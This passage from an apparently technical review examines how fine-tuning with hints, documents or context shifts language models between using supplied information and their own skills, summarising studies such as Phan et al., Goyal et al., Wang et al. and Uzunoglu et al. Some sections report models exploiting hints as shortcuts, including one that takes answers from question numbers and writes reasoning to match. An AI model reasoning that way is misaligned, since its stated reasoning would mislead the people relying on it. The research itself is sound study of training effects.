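One method in the same comparison, LUFFY, did make a model worse than its base. LUFFY replaces one of the model's own attempts with a solution from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. It lowered the Llama model's average from 17.8 to 14.7 but raised the Qwen model's to 41.7. Xia and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between how the small and stronger models write solutions. Dependence on hints can't explain the loss, because LUFFY puts no hint in the prompt.

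### Hints only after failure

Phan and colleagues give the model a partial solution only after it has failed a problem, and they remove it from the prompt before the supervised update. In the first pass through the training data, the model tries every problem without help. If all its attempts at a problem fail, it gets the first part of the reference solution on the next pass, and a longer part after each further failure. Once it solves the problem without help, they shorten the hint again.

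If the model has more than a 16% chance of solving a problem in a single unaided attempt, it has a better than even chance of solving it at least once in four attempts, so the hint is more likely to shrink than to grow. In one training run, about 20% of the problems had hints in the second pass and 15% in the third.

It makes sense to give hints only after the model fails, because they can produce a first success to learn from on problems it never solves. Hints add little on problems the model can already solve, and they let it skip the work. Waiting also keeps the model practising on prompts without hints, which are what it will face later.

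Phan and colleagues compared this method with training in which every prompt contained the full solution. That model quickly earned high rewards by giving the answer in a few words. They then tested both models on MMMath, a set of mathematics problems, with three kinds of prompt:

| Test prompt | Hints only after failure | Full hints always |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 38.4 | 33.6 |
| Correct solution | 93.8 | 95.2 |
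| Shuffled solution | 25.5 | 20.4 |

The model trained with full hints did slightly better when shown a correct solution and clearly worse without one. Phan and colleagues also conclude that their own model resists bad hints better. However, the shuffled solution lowered its score by 12.9 points and the other model's by 13.2, so its lead with shuffled solutions is mostly the lead it already had without hints.

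They give no base score for this test, so the 33.6 could be a loss or a smaller gain. In another experiment, which does include a base score, their own method raised Qwen2.5-3B's average on mathematics tests without hints from 16.1 to 26.8, while reinforcement learning without hints reached 19.7.

A simulation gives clearer evidence that constant hints can do harm. Each artificial problem required several decisions, and the simulated model could either work through them or pick one of 100 final answers directly. When every training problem came with a full solution, picking the visible answer always earned the reward. After this training, the model scored 1% without hints, the rate expected from guessing, even on easy problems. The simulation's settings imply that it could initially solve between about 23% and 63% of the easy problems, depending on the number of decisions. It had stopped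 working through the problems, though it may still have been able to make many of the decisions correctly.

Two variations help to explain what went wrong:

- **Full hints on every problem, removed before the update.** The model reached 71% on the hard training problems but only 1% on new problems. It had memorised answers. Removing a hint from the prompt is not enough if the model's attempt merely repeats the answer that the hint gave away.
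- **Hints only after failure, left in the prompt.** The model also trained on its attempts without hints, and it scored 99.3% on easy problems. Leaving hints in the prompt did not damage the easy skills when the model had regular practice without them, though it reached only 0.4% on hard problems.

Phan and colleagues' full method scored over 99% on both easy and hard problems. These figures come from a simulation with a built-in option to skip the work, which is much simpler than a language model. They show how constant hints can replace a skill, but they don't measure how often this happens.

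### A hint that the model discovers during training

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, studied a hint that a model would not recognise at first. They used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, numbering each with its own answer, so a problem whose answer was 42 became question 42. For problems about code, they put the correct answer at the start of the prompt without identifying it as the answer.

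Zhang and colleagues first trained one model on clean prompts, then trained another on prompts with hidden answers until it earned higher rewards than the first. The second model's rewards rose quickly as it learned to use the hints. When they removed the hints or made them misleading, the second model did worse than the first. They conclude that the second model had lost its ability to reason.

Comparing two tuned models is not enough to support that conclusion. The second model would also fall behind the first if the hint had only kept it from improving, because the first had practised solving the problems.

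Zhang and colleagues found better evidence that the hint was deciding the answers. They cut off the model's written reasoning at several points and sampled answers from each. On problems the model got right only with the hint, the answers usually agreed early on, before the reasoning could have led to them. Agreement grew more gradually on problems the model could solve without the hint.

For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, this early agreement separated the two groups with a score of 0.923, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model seems to have taken the answer from the question number and then written reasoning to go with it.

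### Rewarding hint use also changes answers without hints

Training only on prompts with hints can change what a model does without them. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, showed this with a very small language model and 800 artificial questions, each with four possible answers. They first taught the model probabilities for the answers. It also learned to take account of hints from two sources, one fairly informative and one uninformative.

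They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for choosing whatever answer the hint suggested. (The other reinforcement-learning experiments described here rewarded correct answers, whether or not the model used the hints.) A penalty discouraged the model from straying too far from its earlier predictions on the same prompts. All the prompts in this stage contained hints, so neither the reward nor the penalty applied to prompts without them.

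Guo and colleagues measure the effect of a hint in *log-odds*, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the hinted answer. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0. They break down the tuned model's response to a hint as:

response = A + B − C

A is the response to the hint before the reward training. B is the change in log-odds from training when the hint is present, and C is the change when it is absent.

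Suppose the hinted answer is correct and the model gives it a probability of 50% before the reward training, with or without the hint, so A is 0. Training then raises the answer's log-odds to 1.67 (84%) with the hint and lowers them to −0.5 (38%) without it. B is 1.67 and C is −0.5, so the response is 2.17. Almost a quarter of the hint's apparent effect comes from the model getting worse without it, which the tuned model's results alone would not show.

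In the experiment, the predictions without hints drifted substantially. The reward training also gave the uninformative source a strong influence on the answers. Across questions, the strength of the model's response to one source correlated with the strength of its response to the other at about 0.8. After Guo and colleagues added the drift back in, the correlation fell to 0.32. Much of the similarity therefore came from changes in the answers without hints.

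The drift occurred even though Guo and colleagues used LoRA. But a change in probabilities isn't necessarily a loss of ability, and they did not measure accuracy on these artificial questions. They also chose a stage of training at which the results resembled those of real language models, and they caution that the experiment doesn't establish why real models follow hints.

Guo and colleagues tested released models on multiple-choice questions with an added sentence such as "My dog thinks the answer is (C)." In Qwen 3.5 2B, this raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by 2.4 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to about 92%. In another test, the prompt described a predictor that was never right, so a sensible reader would rule out its choice. The log-odds of that choice still rose by 2.0 in Qwen and 1.7 in Gemma 4 E2B. The researchers had no earlier checkpoints of these models,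 so they couldn't determine when in training the habit of following hints arose.

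## When fine-tuning makes models ignore supplied information

Fine-tuning can also make a model rely less on the information in its prompt. Researchers have found this with passages that contradict the model's knowledge, sentences buried in long documents, and videos. In the clearest cases, the model could predict many of the training answers without the supplied information.

### Reliance on context that rises and then falls

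Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tested three models of about 7 billion parameters every 50 steps during instruction tuning, the supervised fine-tuning that teaches a model to carry out requests. The tests gave the models context that conflicted with what they had memorized. In one test, a passage reports that Afghanistan moved its capital to Herat after an earthquake in 2030, and the question asks for the capital. Answering "Herat" counts as relying on the context, and answering "Kabul" counts as relying on memory. Another test asks for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in the word "heavy" instead of the familiar "fonder".

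As Llama 2 7B trained on TULU, a general instruction dataset, its reliance on conflicting context rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%. It rose from 40% to almost 90% on invented world facts, such as the one about Herat, and from 40% to 70% on the quotes, before declining on both. The model's average score on four standard benchmarks kept rising long after these declines began. Goyal and colleagues call this pattern *context-parametric inversion*, where "parametric" refers to knowledge stored in the model's parameters.

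The final 35% is still slightly above the model's 30% before tuning, so it doesn't show a loss compared with the base model. Fine-tuning first taught the model to use conflicting context and then undid most of that gain. Testing the model only before and after training would have shown little change.

It's also debatable whether the decline is a fault. A model that ignores a passage claiming that Enrico Fermi painted the *Mona Lisa* is resisting a misleading hint, and Goyal and colleagues accept that the best balance depends on the use. The model fails more clearly on the quotes, because the user has asked for the unusual ending. Adding the instruction "Answer the question based on the input context only" did not prevent the decline.

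Newer models still have trouble when the context contradicts what they know. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71% to 56% in such cases, but the result doesn't show which stage of training was responsible.

### Training on answers the model already knows

Goyal and colleagues found that overfitting was unlikely to explain the decline, because reliance on context often peaked well before the end of the first epoch. New facts learned in training did not explain it either. About 5% of Alpaca, another instruction dataset, mentions countries or their capitals. When the researchers removed those examples, reliance on context in questions about capitals still fell.

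Reliance on context also fell in models fine-tuned only on the roughly 30% of Alpaca examples that include context, and even in models fine-tuned on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which every passage contains the answer word for word. This suggests that the drop was not just due to a shortage of training examples with context.

The SQuAD result seems to contradict Shen and colleagues' finding that training on documents that always contain the answer can make a model do badly with distracting documents. The results may differ because Shen and colleagues' much shorter training ended while the model's reliance on the document was still rising. The tests also weren't equivalent, because Shen and colleagues' distracting documents lacked the answer, whereas Goyal and colleagues' passages gave a false one.

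Goyal and colleagues attribute the decline to training examples that include context the model doesn't need. A question about which country Lionel Messi plays for may come with an overview of his career, but the model probably knows the answer already. In other examples, the model needs the context only briefly. If the task is to list the top five goalscorers from a given country, the first player named reveals the country, and the model can list the rest from memory. To rank players by a supplied table of scores, however, the model needs the table throughout.

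To find examples that didn't need their context, the researchers removed the context and measured how well the model could still predict the answer. They then discarded the 25% of examples with the most predictable answers. Afterward, reliance on context barely fell with Alpaca and did not fall with SQuAD. Their explanation is that examples that need the context have the most influence early in training, while examples the model can answer without it have the most influence later.

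The smaller dataset probably doesn't explain the improvement, since keeping only 30% of Alpaca had not prevented the decline. But the remaining examples were also harder, which might have only delayed the decline. The filtered Alpaca data also produced lower scores on the standard benchmarks.

Other remedies helped only on some tests. Adding examples with false facts, equal to 10% of Alpaca, made models rely more on context in similar questions about people but not in the quotes. It also lowered accuracy on SQuAD from 76% to 62%. Updating only the query and key matrices, which control what a model attends to, helped with the invented world facts but not with the biographies or quotes.

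### The chat template and buried sentences

Instruction tuning can also make a model worse at finding a sentence in its prompt, even when the prompt doesn't contradict what the model learned in training. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park inside a long, unrelated text and asked the model about it. They measured recall, the share of expected key words that appeared in the answer.

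They tested eight open models before and after their developers' instruction tuning. They ran the tuned models with and without the *chat template*, the markers that separate the user's text from the model's reply. With the template, six of the eight had lower recall than their base models. All eight had higher recall without the template than with it. The worst-affected model's recall fell from 100% before tuning to 84.7% afterwards with the template, but was 99.3% without it. The model therefore still had the ability, but used it less reliably with the template.

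The other five losses were between 0.4 and 7.4 points. In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues report a much larger loss for HypeNet-9B, a model with a different attention design. After fine-tuning on written reasoning, its score on a similar test with very long inputs fell from 67.2% to 9.4%.

Wang and colleagues found that the template shifted attention away from the user's text and towards the model's own reply. When they artificially increased attention to the user's text, Llama-2-13B-Chat's recall rose from 92.1% to 93.8%. Its recall without the template was 95.8%, so the adjustment recovered a little under half of the loss. They chose the strength of the adjustment using results from the same test, so the true benefit may be smaller. The shift in attention may therefore explain only part of the loss.

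They suspected that the models had learned this bias from training examples that depend little on the user's text, so they gave each example a context-dependency score:

s(Y) = (1/|Y|) Σ_{y in Y} max_h Σ_{x in X} Att_h(y, x)

Y is the set of tokens in the reply, X is the user's text up to that point, and Att_h(y, x) is the attention from y to x in head h, one of several parallel parts of the attention mechanism. For each reply token, the formula takes the highest attention to the user's text in any head, then averages these amounts across the reply. If the amounts are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 for a three-token reply, the score is 0.7.

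Wang and colleagues counted an example as context-dependent if it scored above 0.6. Only 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT, 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM met this threshold. These shares are rough, because a model can attend to a passage it doesn't need. Goyal and colleagues tested dependence more directly by removing the context and measuring how well the model predicted the answer. Wang and colleagues also used one small model, TinyLlama, to score the data for every model, although they note that an example's dependence on context varies with what a model already knows.

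They then added a special marker to the context-dependent instructions during training and to every prompt during testing. The table gives four of their nine combinations of model and data. MT-Bench rates general conversation out of 10.

| Model and training data | Recall, ordinary | Recall, marked | SQuAD, ordinary | SQuAD, marked | MT-Bench, ordinary | MT-Bench, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
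| Llama-2-7B, ShareGPT | 33.8 | 70.1 | 76.8 | 79.1 | 6.49 | 5.74 |
| Llama-3-8B, ShareGPT | 89.6 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 84.8 | 7.44 | 7.16 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraChat | 98.5 | 97.3 | 83.8 | 85.8 | 5.71 | 5.81 |
| Llama-2-7B, WizardLM | 73.8 | 92.5 | 82.9 | 83.1 | 5.78 | 6.23 |

Marking raised recall in six of the nine cases and SQuAD scores in all nine, though SQuAD scores rose by no more than 3 points. It doubled the recall of Llama-2-7B trained on ShareGPT, but recall remained well below the 98.9% that the base model had scored in the earlier, slightly easier test. The trained model's MT-Bench rating fell, and Wang and colleagues warn that the model may also learn to link the marker with the style of the few examples that carry it. A user could avoid this by leaving the marker out of requests that don't need it.

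### A video model that answers without the video

A model can also start using part of its input less while its score stays the same. In *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about videos, on short clips of simple actions from the SSv2 dataset. The answer options described different actions with the same objects, such as moving something left or right, so the model should have needed the video to choose between them.

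They first removed every question that the base model answered correctly in all three attempts without the video. They filtered their test questions the same way, including those from Perception Test, a benchmark with different videos and more freely worded options. VETO, in the last row of the table, is their proposed remedy.

| Accuracy (%) | SSv2, with video | SSv2, text only | Perception Test, with video | Perception Test, text only |
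|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.1 | 19.3 | 61.1 | 21.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 89.6 | 49.8 | 61.1 | 38.3 |
| VETO | 89.2 | 25.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

On SSv2, ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to use both the video and patterns in the wording. The gain from seeing the video grew from 29.8 points to 39.8. The wording patterns also helped, because the training and test options came from the same 47 templates. Filtering had not removed these patterns because it could detect only those the base model already used.

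After fine-tuning, the score on Perception Test with video stayed at 61.1%, but accuracy from the text alone rose by 17.0 points, so the gain from seeing the video shrank from 39.8 points to 22.8. If the model had kept all its skill with videos and also learned to get answers from the text, its score with video should have risen, unless both methods solved the same questions. Shin and colleagues conclude that the text had replaced part of what the model used to get from the video. If so, the model lost some of its ability to use video, and its score stayed the same because correct answers from the text made up for the loss.

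The 17 points probably overstate this loss. Perception Test questions have three options, so random guessing would score about 33%. The base model scored only 21.3% without the video because the filter had removed many of the questions it guessed correctly. A tuned model that guessed differently would therefore gain about 12 points without learning any shortcut. On SSv2, random guessing would score about 26%, so the tuned model's 49.8% is strong evidence that it learned a shortcut.

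For Perception Test, the model's certainty provides better evidence. Without the video, its uncertainty over the options fell from about 82% of the maximum before tuning to 33% afterwards. The tuned model had largely settled on an answer from the text, though its answers were only slightly better than guesses. Overall accuracy was unchanged, but accuracy on questions about memory rose from 41.5% to 45.0%, while accuracy on questions about semantics fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. Shin and colleagues do not report how many questions the model answered correctly before tuning but incorrectly afterwards.

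### Blocking the shortcut during training

VETO prevents fine-tuning from changing how the model responds to the patterns of internal activity that text alone produces. Shin and colleagues ran 400 questions through the base model without the accompanying videos and recorded the inputs to each layer. They found the main directions that together account for 95% of the strength of these inputs. Each layer had about 250 such directions on average, roughly 7% of the total.

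LoRA adds BA to the original weights W₀. After every training step, VETO changes A as follows:

A ← A(I − UUᵀ)

I is the identity matrix, and the columns of U are the text directions. The change removes the part of A that responds to those directions. For any input u made up only of text directions, (W₀ + BA)u = W₀u, so the layer gives the same output as before fine-tuning.

On SSv2, VETO reduced the rise in text-only accuracy from 30.5 points to 6.0 and lowered accuracy with video by only 0.4 points, so the model could learn the task almost as well without the shortcut. Blocking the same number of random directions had almost no effect on the shortcut. Removing the text directions only once, after training, reduced accuracy with video to 82.4%.

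VETO also beat ordinary fine-tuning on five other benchmarks, by 1.5 to 3.4 points. Ordinary fine-tuning still beat the base model on four of them, and on AoTBench it raised accuracy from 41.3% to 53.1%. It did worse only on MVBench, where accuracy fell from 58.0% to 56.5%, so a shortcut did not usually cancel the benefits of training. VETO's drawback is that it also prevents the model from learning valid new uses of text in the blocked directions.

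### Which source training strengthens

These results and over-reliance on hints could both occur because training strengthens whichever source predicts the target in that data with the least change to the model. If a document always contains an answer that the model can't produce from memory, using the document is easier than memorising the answer, but a model that can already produce the answer can ignore the document. Training can strengthen more than one source at once, as it did with the video and the wording in SSv2.

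After training, any source a model uses can be called the easiest one to use, so to test this condition, researchers have to measure or change how useful a source is before training. Goyal and colleagues did this by removing the examples with the most predictable answers. Shen and colleagues mixed useful and useless documents, and Malu and colleagues chose solved examples in different ways.

In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on the same instruction data, once with relevant passages and once without. When the test prompts included passages, the models trained with passages scored 5.5 points higher on average across 11 datasets. On a dataset of conflicting passages, they scored 11 to 21 points higher. When the prompts had no passages, the models trained with passages did worse than those trained without. These comparisons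 are between tuned models, not with the base models.

Lee and colleagues also trained models on false facts. The models trained without passages in their prompts memorised the false facts more strongly and lost more of their earlier knowledge. The condition predicts this, since a model that can read a fact in its prompt can learn to answer without storing it.

Wang and colleagues' results and Shin and colleagues' results are consistent with the condition, but neither test it directly. Wang and colleagues compared released models without varying the data they were trained on, and their marker labelled the context-dependent examples without changing how many there were. VETO shows that the model didn't need the shortcut, but not why the shortcut formed. A direct test would vary how well the wording of the options predicts the answer. Shin and colleagues reshuffled the options in every epoch,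 which made almost no difference, and they did not identify the patterns that remained.

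## Why training can favour the hint over the skill

If training strengthens whichever source of information is easiest to use, it could favour a hint over a skill for several reasons. Jiang and colleagues blamed the many small edits in their training data. A good hint may also make the answer so predictable that the model has little left to learn. Both explanations account better for why a model might fail to gain a skill than for why it might lose one.

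The most direct evidence on lost abilities comes from Uzunoglu and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on documents that always supported the right answer. When tested without documents, these models scored 4.5 points lower on average than models tuned on irrelevant documents. Only about half of that gap was a loss compared with the untuned models, and the rest came from improvement in the models tuned on irrelevant documents.

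### Small edits and copied code

Jiang and colleagues wrote that over-reliance on the buggy line "might be caused by" a bias towards small changes, since most fixes in the training data are small. They suggested balancing small and large repairs in the data, or training separate models for large ones, but tested neither idea.

Suppose a buggy line has 20 tokens and the fix changes 2 of them. A model that copies the line gets 18 tokens right, or 90%, without using any information about what the program is for.

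Real fixes are often this small. Ding, Ray and colleagues (*Patching as Translation*, 2020) collected about 60,000 one-line fixes from Java projects and found that 51.1% changed a single token. They trained a model from scratch on about 55,000 of the fixes. After ten passes through the data, it correctly predicted about 83% of the tokens in unseen fixes when given the correct preceding tokens. But it produced only 4.5% of whole fixes correctly, because most of its early progress came from copying.

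Further training raised token accuracy by only about 2 points but the share of correct fixes by about 7. The loss function helps explain why copying stopped helping. Suppose a model gives each of the 18 unchanged tokens a probability of 0.99 and each of the 2 correct replacements a probability of 0.001. The unchanged tokens add about 0.2 to the loss and the replacements add 13.8. Training therefore pushes hardest on the tokens that copying gets wrong, and copying reduces the loss less than the 90% figure suggests. A preference for common small replacements could still persist.

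Ding and colleagues also found that nearly 90% of the fixes needed at least one token that was missing from the buggy line, just as the fix for SORT_NUMBERS needed `value_map`. Their model rarely supplied these tokens. When they added up to 500 tokens of surrounding code to the input, correct fixes fell from 3.3% to 1.8%, and the model still wrote patches that closely resembled the buggy line. This fits the small-edit explanation, but the model had no earlier repair skill to lose.

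A later experiment changed how strongly training rewards copying. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FastFixer*, fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B on students' C programs. The model received a faulty program without the bug's location and had to write out the whole corrected program. The programs averaged almost 100 lines, and no fix in the training data changed more than 10 lines. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model often returned the faulty program unchanged.

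Liu and colleagues then gave the changed statements full weight in the loss and varied the weight of the rest:

| Weight of unchanged statements | Programs fixed | Average edit distance, in lines |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight (ordinary fine-tuning) | 33.0% | 6.1 |
| No weight | 12.6% | 24.1 |
| Random, usually lower weights | 36.8% | 7.6 |
| Higher if related to the fix, random otherwise | 37.1% | 7.8 |

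Reducing the weight on unchanged code led to larger edits and more repairs, as expected if unchanged code teaches a model to copy. But the gain was only about 4 points, and nearly all of it came from the random weights. With no weight on unchanged code, the model rewrote far too much, so repair requires some copying.

Liu and colleagues did not test the untuned model with the same prompt, so their results don't show that fine-tuning increased copying. Their model also had much more to copy than the models in the 2023 experiment, which wrote only the replacement lines.

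Training a model to repair programs can also bias it towards large edits instead of small ones. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) describes repair models that rewrite large parts of a program when a small change would do. It attributes this to training that aims for correct repairs regardless of how much of the program changes, and its remedy is a reward that accounts for the size of the edit.

Copying also can't explain losses in models that were never given the faulty code, such as StarCoder-3b or the version that Silva and colleagues fine-tuned with the code hidden. The small-edit explanation is still plausible for patches like those for SORT_NUMBERS, but it doesn't explain every loss after fine-tuning.

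### A good hint leaves less to learn

A good hint can weaken learning even if the model copies nothing from it. A language model gives every possible token i a score zᵢ, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If c is the correct token, the loss is −log p_c, which equals −z_c + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Its derivative with respect to the correct token's logit is:

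∂L/∂z_c = p_c − 1

The gradient on that logit therefore has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct token. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 without a hint and 0.95 with one, the hint cuts the gradient from 0.5 to 0.05.

Training passes this gradient back through the network, so, other things being equal, the parameters that could compute the answer without the hint are also adjusted about a tenth as much. A model trained this way may never learn the skill, because the hint has already made the loss small.

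However, the gradient still pushes the correct token's logit up. A weaker push does not undo what the model already knows, so it cannot by itself explain why a model loses a skill.

One possible explanation is interference. A hint and a skill may depend on some of the same parameters, so an update that helps the model use the hint can disturb the skill. If every training prompt has a hint, this damage may hardly change the loss, and training then does not correct it. If some prompts had no hint, training would tend to repair the damage because it would raise the loss on those prompts.

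A skill can also lose influence because it is sometimes wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model's own skill picks the right one 80% of the time. The skill adds 1.4 to the log-odds of the answer it picks, which corresponds to a probability of 80%. A hint that is always right adds 3 to the log-odds of the correct answer:

| | Log-odds of the correct answer | Probability | Gradient size |
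|---|---|---|---|
| Skill agrees with the hint (80% of cases) | 4.4 | 0.988 | 0.012 |
| Skill disagrees with the hint (20% of cases) | 1.6 | 0.832 | 0.168 |

When the two agree, training pushes the model to rely on its skill more, with an average force of 0.8 × 0.012, or about 0.010. When they disagree, training pushes the model to rely on the skill less, with a force of 0.2 × 0.168, or about 0.034. Overall, training reduces the model's reliance on the skill, even though the skill is right four times out of five.

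In this simple model the damage is limited. With a strong hint of fixed size, the skill's contribution to the log-odds settles at about half its original value. The model's confidence without the hint then falls from 80% to about 67%, but its most probable answers stay the same, so a test that counted only those answers would show no loss.

### Eight documents with each question

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested whether relevant information in the prompt changes what a model learns. They used LoRA to fine-tune five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about law, health, economics and psychology. They tuned separate models for each subject.

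Every training prompt contained eight "documents", each a single sentence written by another language model. None, four or all eight were relevant, and the relevant ones supported the right answer. For example, one question asks which condition produces symptoms similar to anxiety, and the answer is hyperthyroidism. A relevant sentence explains that this condition involves an overactive thyroid gland, while an irrelevant one describes how companies follow a leading firm's prices. The number of documents stayed the same, so the models differed mainly in how much useful information their training prompts contained.

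The researchers then tested the models on new questions with eight supporting sentences, eight conflicting sentences or no documents. The conflicting sentences pointed towards a wrong answer without naming it. The main comparisons are between tuned models, but the paper's appendix also gives scores for the untuned ones. The table shows average accuracy over the four subjects, in percent, with no documents in the test prompt:

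| Model | Untuned | Tuned, 0 relevant | Tuned, 4 relevant | Tuned, 8 relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 23.4 | 28.6 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| 1.7B | 39.7 | 40.6 | 39.3 | 37.0 |
| 4B | 50.0 | 54.4 | 51.4 | 49.1 |
| 8B | 57.9 | 57.6 | 56.4 | 55.9 |
| 14B | 63.5 | 64.7 | 62.3 | 58.4 |

For every model, accuracy without documents was lower when the training documents were more relevant. But after training with eight relevant documents, the 0.6B model scored 23.2%, almost the same as its 23.4% before fine-tuning. It had missed an improvement of about 5 points, but had lost almost nothing on average. The results for the 4B model were similar.

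The 14B model's accuracy fell from 63.5% to 58.4%. It dropped by 6 to 7 points in health, economics and psychology but stayed level in law. The other four models lost 0.2 to 2.7 points. The reported percentages are consistent with test sets of about 140 to 180 questions per subject, so losses this small could be due to chance. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested whether the trend among the tuned models was statistically significant, but did not test the difference between the tuned and untuned models.

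The documents had a larger effect when they were present in the test:

| Model | Supporting, untuned | Supporting, tuned on 0 relevant | Supporting, tuned on 8 relevant | Conflicting, untuned | Conflicting, tuned on 0 relevant | Conflicting, tuned on 8 relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 60.7 | 47.7 | 73.8 | 15.3 | 25.6 | 8.9 |
| 1.7B | 73.9 | 68.5 | 79.6 | 25.0 | 32.2 | 17.7 |
| 4B | 82.2 | 81.2 | 87.8 | 34.6 | 39.0 | 22.3 |
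| 8B | 85.6 | 84.1 | 89.7 | 37.3 | 41.5 | 23.5 |
| 14B | 85.4 | 86.3 | 89.8 | 36.9 | 43.0 | 28.5 |

When given conflicting documents, all five models tuned on relevant documents scored 6 to 14 points below their untuned versions. This is good evidence that the training increased over-reliance, since the untuned models were given the same misleading sentences.

Part of the fall may still reflect weaker knowledge. Conflicting documents lowered the untuned 4B model's score by 15.4 points compared with no documents, and the tuned model's by 26.8. The extra drop of 11.4 points suggests that the tuned model relies more on the documents. For the 14B model, the extra drop was only 3.3 points. Tuning lowered its score with conflicting documents by 8.4 points, but most of that decline also occurred without any documents.

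Training on irrelevant documents had the opposite effect on the smaller models. The 0.6B model's accuracy with supporting documents fell from 60.7% to 47.7%, so it became worse at using good information. The larger models hardly changed.

Making half of the documents irrelevant gave little protection. With conflicting documents, the 4B model scored 22.2% after training on four relevant documents and 22.3% after training on eight. Shen and colleagues' mixture worked much better, probably because some of their training prompts contained no useful document. Here every prompt in the half-relevant condition still had four sentences supporting the right answer, so the models could rely on finding one.

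### Checking the prompt format

Uzunoglu and colleagues checked whether the unfamiliar prompt format caused the decline without documents. They retested the models with eight irrelevant documents in the prompt, which was the training format for the models tuned on irrelevant documents.

The models tuned on relevant documents did not recover when given irrelevant ones, which suggests that missing documents did not cause the decline. The 14B model scored 58.2% with irrelevant documents and 58.4% with none. Across the five sizes, the models tuned on eight relevant documents remained 3.7 to 7.5 points behind those tuned on irrelevant ones.

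The models tuned on relevant documents were never trained on prompts full of irrelevant ones, so the unfamiliar format may have contributed to their lower scores. The models tuned on four relevant documents had irrelevant sentences in every training prompt, yet they still scored 3.1 points lower on average than those tuned only on irrelevant documents. This makes a simple format problem unlikely, although their training prompts also always included some relevant sentences. A different prompt might still elicit more of the models' stored knowledge.

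### What the weights need to store

Uzunoglu and colleagues propose that when the prompt supplies information, a model has less need to store it in its weights. They call this the *Information Abundance Paradox* and support it with a mathematical result about the minimum information the weights must hold.

Let τ stand for the task, W for the model's weights and k for the size of the context. The *mutual information* I(W; τ) measures how much the weights reveal about the task. R_k is the model's expected error with context of size k, and ρ is the largest error allowed. The *parametric information frontier* is:

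𝓘_k(ρ) = inf I(W; τ), subject to R_k ≤ ρ

The symbol "inf" means the lowest value that any suitable model can reach or approach. So the frontier is the least task information the weights need to keep the error within the limit.

Suppose each task uses one of eight equally likely rules. To answer every question correctly without seeing examples, a model needs 3 bits of information in its weights to identify the rule. If the prompt contains an example that reveals the rule, the weights need none of that information.

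Uzunoglu and colleagues prove that a longer context never raises the minimum. For any context size m larger than k:

𝓘_m(ρ) ≤ 𝓘_k(ρ)

The proof starts with any model that meets the error limit using the shorter context. If the same model receives the longer context but ignores the added part, it makes the same predictions with the same weights, so its error and stored information do not change. Every solution that worked with the shorter context therefore still works with the longer one. The longer context may also allow more solutions, but these can't raise the minimum amount of stored information needed to meet the error limit.

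This shows that a model can store less when it has more context, but not that training will find such a solution. In the example with eight rules, a model that stores all 3 bits still meets the error limit after the helpful example appears. The minimum a model must store may also stay the same if the extra context is useless. The proof compares possible finished models, so it doesn't imply that fine-tuning will remove knowledge already in the weights.

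Pre-training experiments offer some evidence that longer contexts can reduce how much knowledge a model stores. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models with 20 million to 750 million parameters on the same books, varying only how much text the models could see at once. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions without supporting documents rose as the context window grew to about 2,000 tokens, then declined at longer lengths.

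For the two smallest models, they also filled the longer windows with unrelated 512-token pieces of text. The models' ability to predict new text then stayed almost the same at every window length, so the earlier rise and fall came from having related text in the window, not from the length alone.

### Attention and feed-forward layers

Uzunoglu and colleagues also examined which parts of the models training pushed hardest to change. Besides attention modules, these models have feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and which earlier research had linked with stored facts. If relevant documents lead a model to read the answer instead of storing it, they should shift training towards the attention modules.

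The researchers divided the average size of the gradients in the feed-forward layers by the average size in the attention modules. They compared this ratio between training on eight relevant documents and training on none, for five models and four subjects. The ratio was lower with the documents in all 20 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one, the 0.6B model trained on law.

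The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of relevance, because one group had documents and the other had none. Any added text gives the attention modules more text to process, so irrelevant documents might also have shifted the ratio. Comparing eight relevant documents with eight irrelevant ones would have avoided this problem. Gradient size also measures how strongly training pushes a part of the model to change, not how much knowledge that part gains or loses.

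A second experiment gives stronger evidence because it controls which parts of the model can change. The researchers trained the three smallest models on eight relevant documents, updating either only the attention modules or only the feed-forward layers. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower the attention-only models scored:

| Model | No documents | Supporting documents | Conflicting documents |
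|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −1.9 | +4.5 | −5.9 |
| 1.7B | −1.9 | +9.0 | −10.0 |
| 4B | −2.9 | +2.2 | −12.0 |

Updating only attention made the models better at using good documents and easier to mislead with bad ones. All six of these differences were statistically significant. Without documents, the differences were smaller on average, and only the 4B model's was significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how a model comes to follow its documents than about how it loses knowledge.

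The effect also appeared when the tuned models answered questions. Models tuned on eight relevant documents attended more to the supporting documents than models tuned without any, especially in the middle layers.

### Tasks where reliance did not grow

More context does not always make a model rely on it. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained very small models from scratch on four artificial tasks, varying the number of solved examples in the prompt. They then tested the models with examples that followed either the correct rule or a consistent but wrong one, and used the gap between the two results to measure how much the models relied on the examples.

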